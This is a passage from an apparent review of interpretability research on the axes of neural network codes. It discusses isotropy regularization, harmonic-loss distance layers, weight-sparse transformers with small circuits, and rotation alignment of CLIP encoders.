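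De Varda and colleagues suggest that this might lead to meaningful coordinates because a coordinate of the stream that receives most of its input from a few feed-forward neurons could represent what those neurons respond to. They have not tested this explanation. Their results also hold for Mamba, a type of language model without attention.

The residual stream also affects whether a model's activations look Gaussian. According to *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026), the stream's running sum carries any non-Gaussian shape from layer to layer. In transformers without it, activations can stay close to Gaussian if the weights start orthogonal and the optimiser keeps the layers close to rotations, because each layer then averages over many coordinates. Near-Gaussian activations are easier to store with fewer bits, but they could be harder to interpret, because methods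 such as varimax need a non-Gaussian shape.

### Forcing the variances to be equal

Researchers have nevertheless developed the isotropic Gaussian further than any other structure prior for image encoders. Balestriero and LeCun applied LeJEPA to more than 60 architectures and report stable training for a vision transformer with 1.8 billion parameters. On a dataset of galaxy images, networks trained with LeJEPA on those images alone outperformed DINOv2 and DINOv3, two leading general-purpose image encoders. SIGReg therefore works at a large scale, but the PCA pictures are still the only evidence that people can interpret its features.

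Equal variances may even harm language models. In *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, Rudman and Eickhoff (2023) argue that many earlier papers claiming that isotropy (equal variance in every direction) helps measured it wrongly, using the average cosine between activations. For example, the points (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) vary equally in every direction. Adding 10 to each first coordinate leaves their covariance matrix unchanged but raises their average cosine to 0.99, which would suggest very unequal variances.

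Rudman and Eickhoff instead use a score based on the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. Their formula simplifies to

(participation ratio − 1) / (d − 1)

for d coordinates, so it is 1 when all variances are equal and 0 when only one component varies. For eigenvalues 4 and 1, it is 0.47. Small batches make the score misleadingly low. With 256 samples from an isotropic Gaussian in 768 dimensions, it comes out at about 0.25 instead of 1. They therefore combine each batch's covariance matrix with one estimated from 250,000 activations. Without this correction, performance could drop by as much as 6%.

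They added the score to the training loss while fine-tuning three language models on nine tasks. The sign of the score's weight determined whether training made the variances more or less equal. Making them less equal improved performance on most tasks, and making them more equal reduced it on nearly all.

This does not directly contradict Balestriero and LeCun, whose argument is about a frozen encoder and tasks unknown in advance. Fine-tuning has a known task and can change the encoder to suit it. But making a language model's code isotropic may worsen its performance. Neither result shows whether isotropy makes the code easier to read.

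A model can even satisfy an isotropy penalty without changing its predictions. As *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) points out, the output vectors can compensate for any invertible map of the final activations, including one that whitens them.

### Concentrated variance as a measure of interpretability

Other researchers treat unequal variances as a sign of interpretability. Miller-Golub, Coil and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers*, build on a 2025 proposal by David Baek and colleagues to change how a network computes its output probabilities. Each class gets a point in the space of final activations, and its probability depends on the activation's distance d from that point:

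p = d⁻ⁿ / (sum of d⁻ⁿ over all classes)

If n = 2 and two classes are at distances 1 and 2, their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. In a language model the classes are tokens, so a reader can interpret each token's point as the centre of the activations that lead to that token.

Miller-Golub and colleagues tried several definitions of distance on GPT-, BERT- and Qwen-style models that they trained from scratch on web text. They measured interpretability as the share of variance in the final activations captured by the first five principal components. In the GPT and BERT models, a cosine-based distance concentrated the variance more than standard training did, and the models predicted text about as well or better.

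Activations are easier to summarise when five components hold a high share of the variance, even if nobody can say what those components mean. The share also stays the same under any rotation of the activations. By this standard, the models in which Delisle and Tan found nearly all the variance along one component would be among the most interpretable. Miller-Golub and colleagues also count a high effective rank as good performance, but effective rank rises when variance spreads over more components, so a change that raises their performance score can lower their interpretability score.

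Their second recommendation for language models is the Minkowski distance with exponent 2. By their own definitions, this is the Euclidean distance they compare it with, so any difference in results must come from something else, such as other settings or chance.

### Making most of the weights zero

Constraining the weights can determine the axes even without labels. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

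A neuron that reads one coordinate of the stream has weights such as (1, 0). If the stream were rotated by 45 degrees, the neuron would need the weights (0.71, 0.71), twice as many nonzero weights. A limit on nonzero weights therefore encourages the model to store each concept in few coordinates.

To test whether these models are easier to understand, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a quotation should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could do the task with every other part held at its average value. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predict code equally well. Disabling just the circuit for a task made the model much worse at that task.

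The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the text.

Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by detecting opening brackets and averaging the detector's value over all the preceding text. If this explanation is right, the model should lose track of the depth in long lists, because two open brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. A successful prediction like this is better evidence than a plausible description of top examples.

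Gao and colleagues examined circuits by hand for only three tasks, which they chose for their apparent simplicity, and spent about a day on each. Some parts of the circuits did not keep the same meaning across the training text. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained one at a time, unlike the weights of ordinary models.

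The main drawback of these models is that, according to Gao and colleagues, they are extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the most capable models. For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both. However, Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

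They therefore also tried training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between the two at every layer. Each bridge resembles an SAE whose code consists of the sparse model's activations. The sparse model can then serve as an interpretable substitute for the ordinary one, though the results are preliminary.

### Lining up trained CLIP models

The axes of some trained models' codes can be chosen afterwards without changing the outputs. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained to give a photograph and its caption similar codes. It scores a pair by the cosine between the two codes. Applying the same rotation to both codes leaves every score unchanged, so training does not determine the axes.

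Zhao and Li (2026), in *Low-Interaction-Rank Learning*, compared pairs of CLIP models that differed in their training data or architecture. They trained linear probes for concepts on one model and applied them to the other. The probes' accuracy was 0.28 in the second model's own coordinates and 0.92 after they fitted a single rotation between the two models. The models had apparently learned much the same geometry, but in coordinates that were rotated relative to each other.

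Zhao and Li choose a common set of axes with a procedure they call whitening, although it does more than standard whitening. It makes the covariance of the text codes the identity matrix, then rotates both the text and image codes until the image coordinates are uncorrelated and ordered by variance. This rotation resembles PCA and determines the axes as long as the variances differ. When the variances are close, the axes become unreliable, as principal components do. On artificial data with 3,200 samples, the average error in the axes grew from 0.04 to 0.25 when the smallest gap between variances shrank from 0.90 to 0.23.

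They applied the procedure to photographs from 49 classes, after reducing the codes to 32 dimensions. The first axis separates animals from flowers and fruit, the second picks out vehicles, and the third separates plants from household objects. The first six axes together explain 90% of the variation between natural and man-made things, compared with 48% for the first six principal components of the ordinary codes.

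The choice of photographs probably helped, because the classes were mostly animals, vehicles, plants and household objects, and the differences between these groups were the main ones to find. Zhao and Li also named the axes themselves. The axes did not match perfectly between models. Agreement was 0.84 for two models with different architectures, compared with 0.62 for ordinary principal components. For two models with the same architecture, it was 0.77, compared with 0.72.

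In principle, the same procedure would work on the last layer of a language model, which also scores each possible next token by the inner product of an activation and that token's vector. Earlier layers have no such second set of vectors to fix the axes.

### Results that rest on small encoders

Nobody appears to have trained a large language model so that its activations are orthogonal, uncorrelated and ordered by importance, although such work may exist unpublished or under another name. The closest attempt is Rudman and Eickhoff's penalty, which applies only during fine-tuning and controls how unequal the variances are, but not which axes have the most variance. Models with a concept layer, such as Steerling-8B, rely on labels.

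The evidence that nonlinear networks can learn ordered, PCA-like axes therefore comes from small encoders with at most a few dozen code coordinates, trained on shapes, digits, faces and diamond spectra. So does the evidence that variational autoencoders align their axes with factors of variation. Ross and colleagues used codes with five or ten coordinates when they found that people do better with disentangled codes.
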